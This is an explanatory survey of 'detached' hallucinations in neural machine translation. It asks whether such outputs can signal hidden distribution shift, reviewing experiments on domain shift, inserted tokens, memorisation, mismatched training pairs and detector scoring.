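# Outputs detached from their input as a signal of hidden distribution shift

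## What a detached output is and why it might reveal unfamiliar input

Neural machine translation uses a neural network trained on pairs of sentences in two languages. Such a system sometimes produces a fluent sentence that has little or nothing to do with its input, which researchers call a hallucination. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020) gives an example from a German-to-English model trained only on medical documents. The model translated a verse of the Koran, *So höre nicht auf die Ableugner*, which tells the listener not to heed those who deny the truth, as "Do not drive or use machines."

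The English is faultless, and it is a stock warning from medicine leaflets, typical of the text the model had learned from. A reader who doesn't know German can't spot the error, because that requires comparing the two sentences. The translation keeps only the prohibition from the verse, with *nicht* turned into "do not". Wang and Sennrich also trained a version of the model with a different objective, and for the same verse it produced "Do not apply to dleugner." They preferred this clumsier output because it is at least an attempt to cover the source sentence. Any reader can also see from the mangled word that something went wrong.

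Older statistical systems, which built translations from phrases matched across the two languages, gave this kind of warning more often. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained systems of both types on five separate collections of text, then had each translate a film subtitle line, *Schaue um dich herum* ("Look around you").

| Training text | Neural system | Statistical system |
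|---|---|---|
| Subtitles | Look around you. | Look around you. |
| Koran | Take heed of your own souls. | And you see. |
| IT | Switches to paused. | To Schaue by itself. |
| Medicine | EMEA / MB / 049 / 01-EN-Final Work progamme for 2002 | Schaue by dich around. |
| Law | Sughum gravecorn. | In order to implement dich Schaue. |

In three of the four unfamiliar cases, the statistical system left some German words untranslated. The neural outputs mostly read like lines from the training text, although one, "Sughum gravecorn", was not fluent. Koehn and Knowles worried most about people who use machine translation to get the gist of a foreign text, because fluent but invented output would mislead them.

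### How the source can lose its influence

Most neural translation systems built before large language models have an encoder-decoder design. Wang and Sennrich used the Transformer, the version that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced. The encoder takes the source as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The decoder then writes the translation one token at a time. At step *t* it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary,

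p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the source and y₁ … yₜ₋₁ is the text already written. The system adds a token to the text and repeats the step until it produces an end-of-sentence marker.

Each decoder layer uses these two kinds of context separately. Self-attention relates the current position to the text already written, and cross-attention relates it to the source. In cross-attention, the layer compares a query vector from the decoder with a key vector for each source token, and the softmax function converts the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. The decoder receives the weighted average of the source vectors. Ideally, a decoder about to write "found" would put most of the weight on *gefunden*.

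This design does not force the decoder to use the source. The attention weights add up to 1 whatever the source contains, so cross-attention always produces a mixture, even if most of the weight falls on a full stop. Each layer adds this mixture to the information it already holds about the text so far, and that information passes on even if the mixture is useless. If the source contributes nothing, the probability above reduces to p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁), which is the formula for a plain language model, a system that continues a text. For example, a model trained on medicine leaflets can continue "Do not drive or" with "use machines" without using the German source.

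Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, describe neural translation models as language models of the target language conditioned on a representation of the source. Unlike statistical systems, neural systems have no explicit mechanism to ensure that the translation covers the whole source. They argue that if an unfamiliar sentence yields a representation unlike any from training, it "can be seemingly ignored". They offer this as an explanation but did not measure it.

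In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) divided the credit for each predicted token between the source and the text already written, so that the two shares add up to 1. When they made the model continue from the opening of an unrelated sentence, the source's share fell sharply at every later position, even when that opening was a single token. This shows that a translation can continue with much less influence from its source once it has started wrongly, but because the experimenters supplied the bad opening, it does not show how often models start wrongly on their own. Wang and Sennrich found a related weakness on unfamiliar text. Their model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability than a random sentence only over the first few tokens, and after that gave both similar probabilities.

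### Kinds of detached output

Researchers have used "hallucination" for several overlapping things. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, call a severely inadequate translation of an unaltered source a natural hallucination, and they divide natural hallucinations into detached and oscillatory ones. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, refined the scheme using a corpus of translations that professional translators had annotated. They split detachment into two grades because many of the fluent hallucinations kept some part of the source.

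In a fully detached output, none of the content has support in the source. For a German sentence in the corpus that invites guests to move into their rooms, open the windows and marvel at the view, the model produced "The staff were very friendly and helpful." It produced the same sentence for a source about mobile phones that can do everything except laundry and vacuuming. In a strongly detached output, much of the content lacks support, but some is supported. A complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became a sentence about a hotel "in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station". An oscillatory hallucination is an inadequate output that repeats words or phrases. For a definition of the philosophical term aporia, the model produced "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."

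Some grades are more reliable than others. Two translators labelled the same 400 outputs, and Guerreiro and colleagues measured their agreement with kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.89 for full detachment and 0.86 for oscillation, but only 0.45 for strong detachment. Deciding how much unsupported content counts as "much" is still partly subjective.

Two common kinds of error fall outside the scheme. A mistranslated name or date can do real damage, but it is a failed attempt to translate something in the source, so the source evidently influenced the output. An omission leaves out part of the source without replacing it. Guerreiro and colleagues do not count omissions as hallucinations, though some earlier work did.

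The translators judged detachment by comparing the source with the output, and Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model itself was detached from the source when it wrote those outputs. The difference matters in translation by large language models, where the term *detached* is still used. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) uses both grades for Sinhala–English translation. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, extend the scale down to minimally detached outputs, such as a Dutch translation that adds "North Korea's" to a sentence about an unnamed country's missile programme. They also count refusals as detached, and *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) treats refusals and output in the wrong language as hallucinations. But one refusal that Vasileva and Sim print is an apology for not translating a line that contains profanity. Nothing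 in the source supports the content of the apology, yet the source's swear word caused it. Unsupported content and low dependence on the input are therefore separate properties, even if the first often accompanies the second in encoder-decoder models.

### Shift and the competent regime

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those in its training data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to any given input stays the same. In label shift, the frequencies of the answers change. In concept shift, the relation between input and answer changes. Translation researchers usually speak of domain shift. Koehn and Knowles define a domain as a body of text from one source, which may differ from others in topic, genre, style or level of formality.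 A move from medicine leaflets to scripture is mostly covariate shift, with some concept shift because the same word can need a different translation in a different domain.

A distribution shift is hidden if nobody has told the operator about it and the operator cannot detect it from the fluency of the output. The operator of a public translation service is always in this position because users can paste in any text.

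A shift in the inputs does not always make a model less accurate. The competent regime of a model is the range of inputs on which its error rate stays near the rate measured in testing, and inputs can change a good deal without leaving it. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) present a monitoring method meant to raise an alarm only when the inputs have changed and the model does worse on them. This is hard to judge because correct answers are scarce once a model is in use. One of their test cases is a hospital model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days, and the outcome is known too late to check today's predictions. The usual substitute is to watch the inputs for change, but Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that detecting a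 shift does not show how it affects the model.

Detachment is appealing as a warning sign because an observer can look for it without having the correct answer, which for a translation service is a human reference translation. It also concerns what the model did with the input, which monitoring the inputs alone cannot show.

### Two inferences

Using detached outputs to detect unfamiliar input depends on two inferences that are easy to confuse. The first is that unfamiliar input makes detached outputs more likely. Experimenters can test this directly by choosing the input and counting the outputs, and Wang and Sennrich counted hallucinations in 33–35% of translations outside the training domain against 1–2% within it. The second is that a detached output indicates unfamiliar input. An operator who knows only the outputs needs the second inference, and the first does not establish it.

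Part of the gap comes from how common unfamiliar input is. Suppose the model produces detached outputs for 33% of unfamiliar sentences and 1% of familiar ones. If 100 of 10,000 sentences are unfamiliar, they yield 33 detached outputs and the 9,900 familiar sentences yield 99, so only a quarter of the detached outputs come from unfamiliar input. If half of the 10,000 sentences are unfamiliar, the figures are 1,650 and 50, and 97% of the detached outputs come from unfamiliar input. The probability that a detached output came from unfamiliar input therefore depends on how common such input is, which the operator does not know in advance.

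Detached outputs also have causes other than unfamiliar input. Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs to a training set of 160,000. In one variant, they paired each of 21 English sentences with a thousand unrelated German ones. The resulting model translated a German sentence about avoiding an unpleasant situation in future as a football player's remark about a victory. A model trained without the mismatched pairs translated the same sentence correctly, so the error came from the training data and not from the sentence being too hard for a model of that size. Guerreiro and colleagues found all their examples on clean text from the domain their model was trained on.

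Distribution shift can also cause errors in outputs that still depend on the input. *Salute the Classic* (2024) reports that large language models fine-tuned on one domain still translate markedly worse in others, with errors that include wrong terminology and wrong style as well as hallucination. A translation that uses the wrong legal term may still follow the source word by word, so a measure of dependence on the input would probably miss it. The absence of a flag is therefore weak evidence that the model is still receiving inputs it handles well.

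### How researchers score a detector

Evidence for the second inference has to include the false alarms and the misses. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual form of a detector, which gives each output a score and flags the output if the score passes a threshold. Three measures of detector quality recur in this literature, and one invented example can explain them.

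Suppose a detector ranks 100 outputs, of which 10 are detached and 90 are good, from most to least suspect:

| Place in the ranking | Detached | Good |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 6 | 0 |
| 7–15 | 0 | 9 |
| 16–18 | 3 | 0 |
| 19–54 | 0 | 36 |
| 55 | 1 | 0 |
| 56–100 | 0 | 45 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector ranks a random detached output as more suspect than a random good one. With 10 detached outputs and 90 good ones, there are 900 such pairs. The top six detached outputs rank above all 90 good ones, the next three rank above 81 each, and the last ranks above 45. The detector therefore orders 828 of the 900 pairs correctly, which is an AUROC of 92%, compared with 50% for guessing.

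The other two measures fix a threshold based on recall, the share of detached outputs that the detector flags. For 90% recall, the detector must catch nine of the ten, so the threshold lies just below place 18. Nine of the 90 good outputs are also above it, giving a false positive rate of 10%. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues report the false positive rate at 90% recall. Precision at 90% recall is the share of flagged outputs that really are detached, here nine of 18, or 50%. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) reports this measure.

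Precision falls as detached outputs become rarer, while AUROC and the false positive rate stay the same. With 900 good outputs instead of 90, spread over the ranking in the same proportions, AUROC stays at 92% and the false positive rate at 10%. But the threshold that catches nine detached outputs now also flags 90 good ones, so precision drops from 50% to 9%. Dale and colleagues used a corpus of translations that earlier detectors had flagged as suspect. Hallucinations are much rarer in ordinary traffic, so a larger share of the detectors' alarms would be false there.

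## Experiments that provoke detached outputs

Researchers can make a translation model produce detached outputs by giving it text on a new subject, inserting a single word into a sentence, or putting mismatched sentence pairs into its training data. Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2022 and used small models, typically trained on between 100,000 and 5 million sentence pairs. The large language models now used for translation fail in this way far less often. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) describes natural hallucination in them as "very rare", and gathering examples required translating a huge amount of text. The older experiments are still informative about causes, because researchers who train a small model from scratch control exactly what is in its training data.

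### New subject matter

The Koehn and Knowles comparison that produced the "Look around you" translations also measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how much an output's words and short phrases overlap with those of a human reference translation. Their neural system trained on medicine scored 39.4 on medical text, 3.9 on law and 2.0 on IT. The statistical system trained on the same text fell less steeply, from 43.5 on medical text to 10.2 on law and 8.5 on IT. But detached and clumsy outputs may both share few words with the reference, so a human reader, not BLEU, has to distinguish them.

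Müller and colleagues added human ratings. They trained a Transformer on 1.1 million German–English sentence pairs from medicine and tested it on medicine, law, IT, the Koran and film subtitles. The first author rated 100 sentences per domain without knowing which system had written each translation, with human reference translations mixed in as a check. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was inadequate and at least partly fluent. Outside medicine, 35% of the neural system's translations were hallucinations, compared with 4% of a statistical system's. On medical text the figures were 2% and 1%. The rater also classed 2% of the human references as hallucinations, so the neural system's 2% may just be rating error.

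Outside medicine, the neural and statistical systems had almost the same average BLEU (11.7 and 11.8), so the score did not show the difference between them. The neural system translated *Aber geh subtil dabei vor* ("But be subtle about it") as "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment".

Such failures might have a simpler explanation, either that the other texts are harder to translate in general or that they contain too many unknown words. Müller and colleagues checked the first possibility by training a second model on all five domains, and the second by counting the words in each test set that never occur in the medical training text.

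| Test domain | Words unseen in medical training | BLEU, trained on medicine | BLEU, trained on all domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 2.4% | 61.5 | 61.4 |
| Law | 9.4% | 25.3 | 62.3 |
| IT | 20.1% | 17.1 | 44.7 |
| Subtitles | 18.2% | 3.4 | 18.5 |
| Koran | 18.6% | 1.1 | 15.9 |

They concluded that the other domains are not inherently harder. This is convincing for law, where the second model did as well as on medicine, but less so for subtitles and the Koran, where even a model trained on such text scored below 20. Still, every score rose a great deal once the training data covered the domain. Unknown words don't fully explain the results either, since IT has the largest share of them and the medical model still did far better on IT than on subtitles or the Koran.

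Wang and Sennrich repeated the test on the same data with two native German speakers, who gave about 3,600 ratings in total. The rates given earlier, 33–35% outside the training domain and 1–2% within it, come from these ratings. They cover two versions of the model, one of which was trained with label smoothing, a technique that discourages a model from putting all its probability on a single token. The raters agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.54 for adequacy and 0.44 for fluency, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but this disagreement is too small to explain a gap of more than 30 points.

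The size of the effect depends on the domains. *Progressive Translation* (Wang, Liu and Lam, 2023) reports hallucinations in 39% of out-of-domain outputs from a model trained on medicine, but in only 11% from a model trained on TED talks and tested on IT, law and medicine. The TED model was trained on 180,000 sentence pairs and the medical one on 600,000, so a shortage of training data does not explain the difference. The reason may be that talks cover many subjects while medicine leaflets repeat the same formulas, but the experiment did not test this. The TED model translated much worse outside its domain, with an average BLEU of 13.9 against 32.1 within it, yet about nine in ten of its out-of-domain outputs were not hallucinations.

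### How one wrong word can spread

Wang and Sennrich attribute part of the effect to exposure bias, a mismatch between how a model trains and how it runs. In training, the model learns to predict each token of the reference translation from the source and from the reference tokens before it. The loss for one sentence pair is

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where y₁ … yₜ₋₁ always comes from the reference. Researchers call this teacher forcing. In use there is no reference, so the model's own earlier tokens take that place, and some of them may be wrong. The model then has to continue a text that does not translate the source, a situation that never came up in training. The preceding words were always right there, and they were often enough to predict the next one. A model trained in this way can come to rely too heavily on them.

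Wang and Sennrich looked for this over-reliance in the comparison described above, where the model scored the correct translation clearly higher than a random sentence only over the first few tokens. The random sentences, called distractors, came from the medical test set and matched the references in length. On medical sources, the pattern was similar at later positions, but the reference had a much bigger advantage at the start. The model therefore relies on preceding text in both settings, but this does more harm on unfamiliar text because the model is more likely to begin wrongly.

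Müller and colleagues print an output in which the same thing happens halfway through a sentence. The German source compares Turkey's production with China's, and the model wrote "the production in slkei is 1.3% of a Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cell". Apart from the garbled country name, the translation follows the source as far as "Chinese", then continues with the name of a cell line used in making drugs.

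If hallucinations are improbable only at the start, as this account suggests, a wider beam search should find more of them. Beam search, the usual method for choosing a translation, keeps the *k* most probable partial translations at each step, where *k* is the beam size, and picks the best complete one at the end. Suppose that a correct translation starts with a token of probability 0.5 and continues with five tokens of probability 0.4 each, while a stock medical sentence starts at 0.05 and continues with five tokens at 0.7. With a beam size of 1, the system takes the correct start and never considers the other. With a beam wide enough to keep both, it compares the probabilities of the full sentences, 0.0051 for the correct translation and 0.0084 for the stock sentence, and chooses the stock sentence.

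The human ratings confirmed this. Wang and Sennrich give the following shares of hallucinations outside the training domain:

| Training | Beam size 1 | Beam size 4 | Beam size 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with label smoothing | 27% | 33% | 39% |
| The same, then minimum risk training | 24% | 26% | 32% |
| Standard, without label smoothing | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| The same, then minimum risk training | 24% | 29% | 33% |

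Minimum risk training is a further stage of training that avoids exposure bias. The model generates several translations of a source itself (four, in this experiment), and a function Δ scores how far each one is from the reference. Training then lowers the expected error,

R = Σ P(ỹ | x) Δ(ỹ, y),

where the sum runs over the sampled translations ỹ. Since these are the model's own outputs, it now trains on text that contains its own mistakes. Afterwards the gap in probability between references and distractors was wider at later positions, so a hallucination carried a small penalty at every step instead of only at the beginning.

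Wang and Sennrich acknowledge that exposure bias can explain only part of the problem. With a beam size of 1, which rules out improbable starts, more than a quarter of the outputs were still hallucinations. After minimum risk training, the share never fell below 24%. Something else must be producing the bad starts. Besides changing the text a model trains on, minimum risk training rewards overlap between the whole output and the reference, so reduced exposure bias may not account for all of the improvement.

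The harm done by wide beams has other explanations too. Koehn and Knowles found that wide beams lower BLEU mainly because the translations get shorter. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, by Ott, Auli and colleagues, relates some of the known faults of neural translation to noisy training data. Wang and Sennrich credit it with linking the beam problem to outputs that copy the source. These explanations are compatible with Wang and Sennrich's, which concerns the number of hallucinations rather than the overall drop in BLEU.

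Experiments that supply a bad start, as Voita and colleagues did, give more direct evidence that one is enough to detach the output from its input. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) added a marker for an unknown word to the beginning of the output and let the model continue. It then selected the sentences whose BLEU was at least 20 without the marker and at most 3 with it. In these cases the model largely ignored the source, even though neither the source nor its domain had changed.

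A count of detached outputs would have suggested that minimum risk training improved the model more than it did. With label smoothing and a beam size of 4, the training cut hallucinations from 33% to 26%, about a fifth. Average BLEU outside the training domain rose only from 11.2 to 12.0, compared with 58.8 on medical text, the training domain, so the model was still almost as far from competent translation as before.

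### One extra word in the input

Experimenters can also provoke detached outputs by altering a sentence without changing its domain. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) used the word "hallucinations" for translations "completely untethered from the source material" and showed that a simple search could find them. According to *Hallucination*, a set of online notes on the paper, the experimenters took German sentences that a recurrent network, an older design than the Transformer, translated acceptably into English. They inserted one token into each sentence and translated it again. If the new translation had almost no words in common with the old one, they counted it as a hallucination.

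According to the notes, the search succeeded for 73% of the test sentences when the model chose the most probable token at each step, and for 48% with beam search. A very small Transformer hallucinated about 15% of the time. These percentages are not comparable with Wang and Sennrich's 33–35%, because the search tried common, rare and mid-frequency tokens as well as punctuation, in several positions, and so measured how easily someone looking for a failure can find one. Beam search reduced hallucinations here, whereas wider beams increased them on unfamiliar domains. The two experiments differ in model, language data and definition of hallucination, and nobody has established which difference explains the opposite effects.

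The best remedy Agarwal and colleagues found was to add perturbed copies of the sentences to the training data. According to the notes, this protected the model mainly against the kinds of token and position in those copies. The model apparently learned to tolerate particular perturbations without becoming much more faithful to the source in general.

Raunak and colleagues asked why some sentences break so easily. They started from the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman's theory of long-tailed data, which contains many nearly unique examples. A model cannot infer the answers to these examples from similar ones, so it has to memorise them. Raunak and colleagues expected memorised sentences to be the ones that break easily.

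To measure memorisation, they trained ten Transformers, each on a different random selection of about 101,000 sentence pairs from a collection of 160,000 taken from TED talks. Each pair was therefore in the training data of some models and missing from that of others. Its memorisation value is

mem(i) = (average score with *i* in training) − (average score without *i*),

where the score compares the model's translation of sentence *i* with the reference. A value near 0 means that the models translate the sentence equally well without having trained on it. A value near 1 means that they get it right only if they have. For the score, Raunak and colleagues mainly used chrF, which measures overlap in sequences of characters, and BLEU.

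They then took the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random ones from the rest of the training data. They inserted 30 tokens, drawn from the 100 most common, one at a time at the start of each sentence, the position the earlier work had found most reliable for causing hallucinations. With chrF as the measure, 51 of the memorised sentences produced at least one hallucination, compared with 1 of the random ones. The memorised sentences produced 431 hallucinations from at most 3,000 insertions.

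The size of the contrast depends on how one measures memorisation. With BLEU it was 42 sentences against 2, but with exact matches between translation and reference it was only 8 against 4. Exact matching is a coarse measure, since a single different word counts as complete failure. The direction was the same with both measures, and hallucinations became steadily more common as the memorisation value rose.

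The experiment cannot separate the effect of memorisation from the effect of a sentence being unusual. One of the most memorised sentences was *mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam*, whose reference translation is "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". Others were lines of arithmetic. Raunak and colleagues observed that these sentences look different from a random selection but did not quantify the difference. An unusual sentence might be fragile because of its form, and also be hard to translate without memorising it.

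Either way, this seriously complicates using detachment as a sign of unfamiliar input. The sentences came from the training data, and the inserted words were among the most common in the language. A monitor that compared the input's subject or vocabulary with the training data would have found nothing unusual. One could call the extra word a very small distribution shift, from a sentence the model had memorised to a nearly identical one it had not. Raunak and colleagues did not measure how memorised sentences relate to out-of-domain ones, leaving that to later work.

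### Rare words and how the model encodes them

Inserting an unknown word into a sentence harms its translation more than inserting a common one. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) reports a similar test on 200 Romanian sentences that a model had translated well and that contained no unknown words. The researchers inserted a marker for an unknown word at various positions and, for comparison, the frequent Romanian word *e*. The marker greatly reduced translation quality, though the effect was weaker when it appeared later in the sentence. In their human-rated data, sentences with at least one unknown word also had the lowest scores, and hallucination was strongly correlated with such words.

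In *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022) looked for the part of the model responsible for hallucinations. They trained an English–German Transformer on 4.5 million sentence pairs, which they treated as news text, and had it translate 7,883 sentences from TED talks. They counted 652 of the outputs, about 8%, as hallucinations. Then they froze the model and trained a probe, a small predictor, to guess the words of the German translation from the model's internal vectors. If the probe is accurate, those vectors contain the information needed to translate the words.

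The probe first used the embeddings, which represent each token before the encoder takes the rest of the sentence into account. It got 39.0% of the words right across all the TED sentences, but 28.6% on those that led to hallucinations. After the sixth and last encoder layer, it got 43.4% and 31.5%. Most of the gap was therefore already present in the embeddings, and Yan and colleagues conclude that hallucination is closely connected with poor embeddings. They found the same pattern in five other domains, where the gap averaged 15.2 points at the embeddings and 16.5 after the last layer.

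On ordinary news text, the probe scored 37.0% at the embeddings and 41.4% after the last layer, slightly less than on the TED talks. Yan and colleagues warn that the two sets are not directly comparable, but the change of domain evidently did not ruin the encoding of every sentence. If their account is right, the problem occurs mainly in sentences whose words the model encodes badly. A new domain would contain more of these sentences than familiar text, which would still contain a few.

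However, some of the gap may arise because both measures depend on the same reference translation. Yan and colleagues called an output a hallucination if it shared almost no words with the reference, and the probe had to predict the words of that reference. If the reference is a very free translation, the output is more likely to count as a hallucination and the probe is more likely to fail, even if the model has encoded the source well. The study is also correlational, since the researchers did not repair the embeddings to see whether the hallucinations went away.

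They also found signs of a problem in the decoder's cross-attention. When they removed it from a single layer, the gap in accuracy between hallucinated sentences and the full set almost closed. But in the last layer, the removal also cut accuracy over the full set from 68.0% to 5.4%, which left hardly any room for a gap, so the result is little help in locating where hallucinations start.

A rare word does not always produce a translation detached from its source. Koehn and Knowles examined words that had never occurred in the training text, and their neural system translated 60.1% of them correctly. The system splits words into smaller pieces, so it can copy an unfamiliar surname or assemble *choreographiertes* as "choreographed". Its errors were often local. In one sentence, it badly mistranslated the verb, so that police who surround a man instead "stabbed him", but it kept the police,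 the man and the rest of the structure.

### Faults in the training data

The football player's remark quoted earlier came from a model that Raunak and colleagues had deliberately trained on mismatched pairs. Such errors are plausible in practice because developers often collect sentence pairs from the web automatically. Raunak and colleagues tried four patterns of mismatch, each with the same number of wrong pairs, and then read the translations of 21 German sentences. The table converts their percentages into counts and adds the BLEU score on a normal test set of TED talks.

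| Mismatched pairs in training | Outputs for the 21 sentences | Test BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations | 33.65 |
| Different sources, different targets | 7 hallucinations | 33.75 |
| Different sources, 21 repeated targets | 9 hallucinations, 8 outputs copied from training | 33.26 |
| 21 repeated sources, different targets | 16 oscillatory hallucinations | 34.03 |
| 21 repeated sources, each with one repeated wrong target | All 21 wrong targets reproduced | 33.89 |

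The type of mismatch determined the type of failure. When many unrelated sources shared a few targets, the model produced fluent detached outputs, nearly all word-for-word copies of a training sentence. When each source was repeated with a thousand different targets, the model produced oscillations, such as a sentence that begins "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades" and then repeats "has been in the past". Raunak and colleagues suggest that this second pattern makes the decoder unstable because it has to learn many outputs for one input, but they did not investigate the mechanism. The effects were weaker in the other direction, from English to German, with 3 hallucinations when nothing was repeated, 2 when targets were repeated, and 10 oscillations when sources were repeated.

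The test scores barely reflected these faults. Three of the four faulty models had a slightly higher BLEU than the clean one, and the fourth scored 0.4 points lower. The wrong pairs took their source sentences from a different collection, WMT, which also matched the 21 sentences, while the normal test set consisted of TED talks. This difference probably explains the scores, because a model could learn to treat the two kinds of text differently and remain accurate on the TED talks.

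This makes the experiment a difficult case for the second inference. The clean model produced no hallucinations on the WMT sentences, even though that text was just as new to it. Yet someone who knew only that the hallucinating model worked well on TED talks would attribute its detached outputs on the same sentences to domain shift. With only 21 sentences, the exact rates mean little, but the difference between 0 and 9, or 0 and 16, is unlikely to be due to chance.

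Too little training data can have a similar effect. Koehn and Knowles trained English–Spanish systems on fractions of a 386-million-word corpus. With 1/1024 of it, about 400,000 words, the neural system translated a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election as *Un órgano de coordinación para el anuncio de libre determinación*, roughly "a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination". It scored 1.6 BLEU, while a statistical system trained on the same words scored 16.4. With 1/32 of the corpus, the neural system translated the headline correctly.

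Faults can also pass between models, since developers use translation models to produce training data. In knowledge distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's translations. In back-translation, a model translates text from the target language into the source language to create more training pairs. Raunak and colleagues counted hallucinations in such data by flagging a pair if its two sentences were among the least similar 1% in meaning and the translation either repeated phrases or appeared for several different sources.

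By this count, the original 160,000 pairs contained 41 hallucinations. When the clean model translated the same sources, it produced 120, and the model trained on repeated targets produced 688. In back-translations of a million English sentences, the repeated-target pattern led to 7,280 hallucinations and the pattern with no repetition led to 5,009. The two patterns with repeated sources led to only 3 and 12, but these counts are probably too low because the method misses most oscillatory outputs. Raunak and colleagues did not train further models on this data to see how much hallucination they would inherit.

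Distillation does not always increase hallucination. Müller and colleagues trained a student on their medical model's translations, and it hallucinated in 33% of out-of-domain cases, compared with 35% for the teacher, a difference too small to mean much. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports that in most language pairs, students that learned from several translations per source sentence hallucinated less than students that learned from one. The exception was English to Bambara, a West African language, where the teacher was poor and the additional translations gave the student more bad examples.

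Training can remove detached outputs as well as cause them. The 2025 work on preference optimization collected hallucinated translations from large language models and trained the models to avoid them. Hallucination rates fell by 96% on average, and by 89% in three target languages not covered in training, while general translation quality stayed the same. As with minimum risk training, a fall in detached outputs does not show that a model has become competent on a wider range of text. A developer who trains them away may also lose a visible sign of distribution shift.

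In these experiments, domain shift is the strongest cause of detached outputs that needs no tampering with the sentence or the training data. But a detached output may equally come from a sentence the model has memorised or from mismatched training pairs. Raunak and colleagues hope that the type of output can help developers trace the fault, with copied sentences pointing to repeated targets in the training data. This clue is not conclusive, because the medical models produced stock sentences from leaflets even though nobody had added mismatched pairs. A better check, which Raunak and colleagues also used, is to translate the same sentence with a model trained on clean data from the same domain. If the second model translates it properly, the new domain alone did not cause the failure.

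## Detached outputs on ordinary text

Experiments that change the subject matter, tamper with a sentence or corrupt the training data show what can detach a translation from its source, but not how often this happens without such interference. The frequency matters for a warning system because every detached output on familiar text would be a false alarm about distribution shift. Guerreiro and colleagues built their annotated corpus to study detached outputs that occur without interference.

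### Searching 1.3 million translations

The experiment used 5.8 million German–English sentence pairs released for WMT 2018, an annual translation competition. A random two thirds of the pairs were used to train a Transformer with about 77 million parameters, and the rest were held out for testing. Bicleaner, a program that scores how well the two halves of a pair match, then removed the doubtful held-out pairs, leaving about 1.3 million. Because the split was random, the test sentences came from the same mix of text as the training data, so there was no domain shift.

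The researchers used ten criteria to pick out suspect translations, because 1.3 million were too many to read in search of a rare failure. Three criteria measured translation quality, two of them using a reference translation. Two detected repetition, either of a phrase within one output or of the same output for several sources. Two used cross-attention, one used the probability the model gave its own output, and one used the disagreement between several translations of the same sentence. The last used a separate model trained to spot replaced words. For each criterion, the researchers took up to 250 of the worst-scoring translations and sampled 250 more from roughly the worst 0.4%.

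This gave 3,415 translations. Two professional translators, who had passed a test and attended three hours of training, labelled them.

| Label | Translations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,048 | 60.0% |
| Error short of hallucination | 1,073 | 31.4% |
| Fully detached | 118 | 3.5% |
| Strongly detached | 90 | 2.6% |
| Oscillatory | 86 | 2.5% |

The 294 hallucinations make up 9% of the corpus, but this is not a natural rate because the corpus contains only translations that looked suspicious. They make up about 0.02% of all 1.3 million translations, which is a minimum because the translators read only some of the suspicious ones. Earlier studies, which used noisier or scarcer data or weaker models, reported rates of 0.2–2% on in-domain text, and Guerreiro and colleagues expected their own rate to be near the lower end of that range.

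The second inference depends heavily on whether a model produces detached outputs for 0.02% or 0.2% of familiar sentences. Suppose again that it produces them for 33% of unfamiliar sentences, and that one sentence in a thousand is unfamiliar. A million sentences then include 1,000 unfamiliar ones, which yield 330 detached outputs. At a rate of 0.02%, the familiar sentences yield about 200 more, so 62% of all detached outputs come from unfamiliar input. At 0.2%, they yield about 2,000, and the share falls to 14%. These figures combine rates from different models and assume a detector that makes no mistakes, so they only illustrate how sensitive the result is.

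The count also depends on how hallucination is defined. Some researchers studying domain shift had counted an output as a hallucination if it shared almost no character sequences with the reference. Guerreiro and colleagues applied that rule to all 1.3 million translations, and it flagged two.

### Familiar text and fragments of training data

A random split removes any systematic difference between training and test text, but individual test sentences can still be unusual. Yet some of the sentences that led to hallucinations look ordinary. A German traveller wrote that a two-person van with a shower and toilet had enough room for both of them. The model translated this as "The staff were very friendly and helpful. The room was clean and comfortable." The output reads like a hotel review, a kind of text the model had apparently seen often. The source is a travel review, so the model failed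 on similar text.

Mismatched training pairs may explain some of these cases. Bicleaner removed about a third of the held-out pairs. The training pairs came from the same collection, so a similar share of them were probably mismatched, unless the general clean-up had already removed the bad ones. Raunak and colleagues had shown that training on mismatched pairs can produce detached outputs, although they added those pairs deliberately and in a regular pattern.

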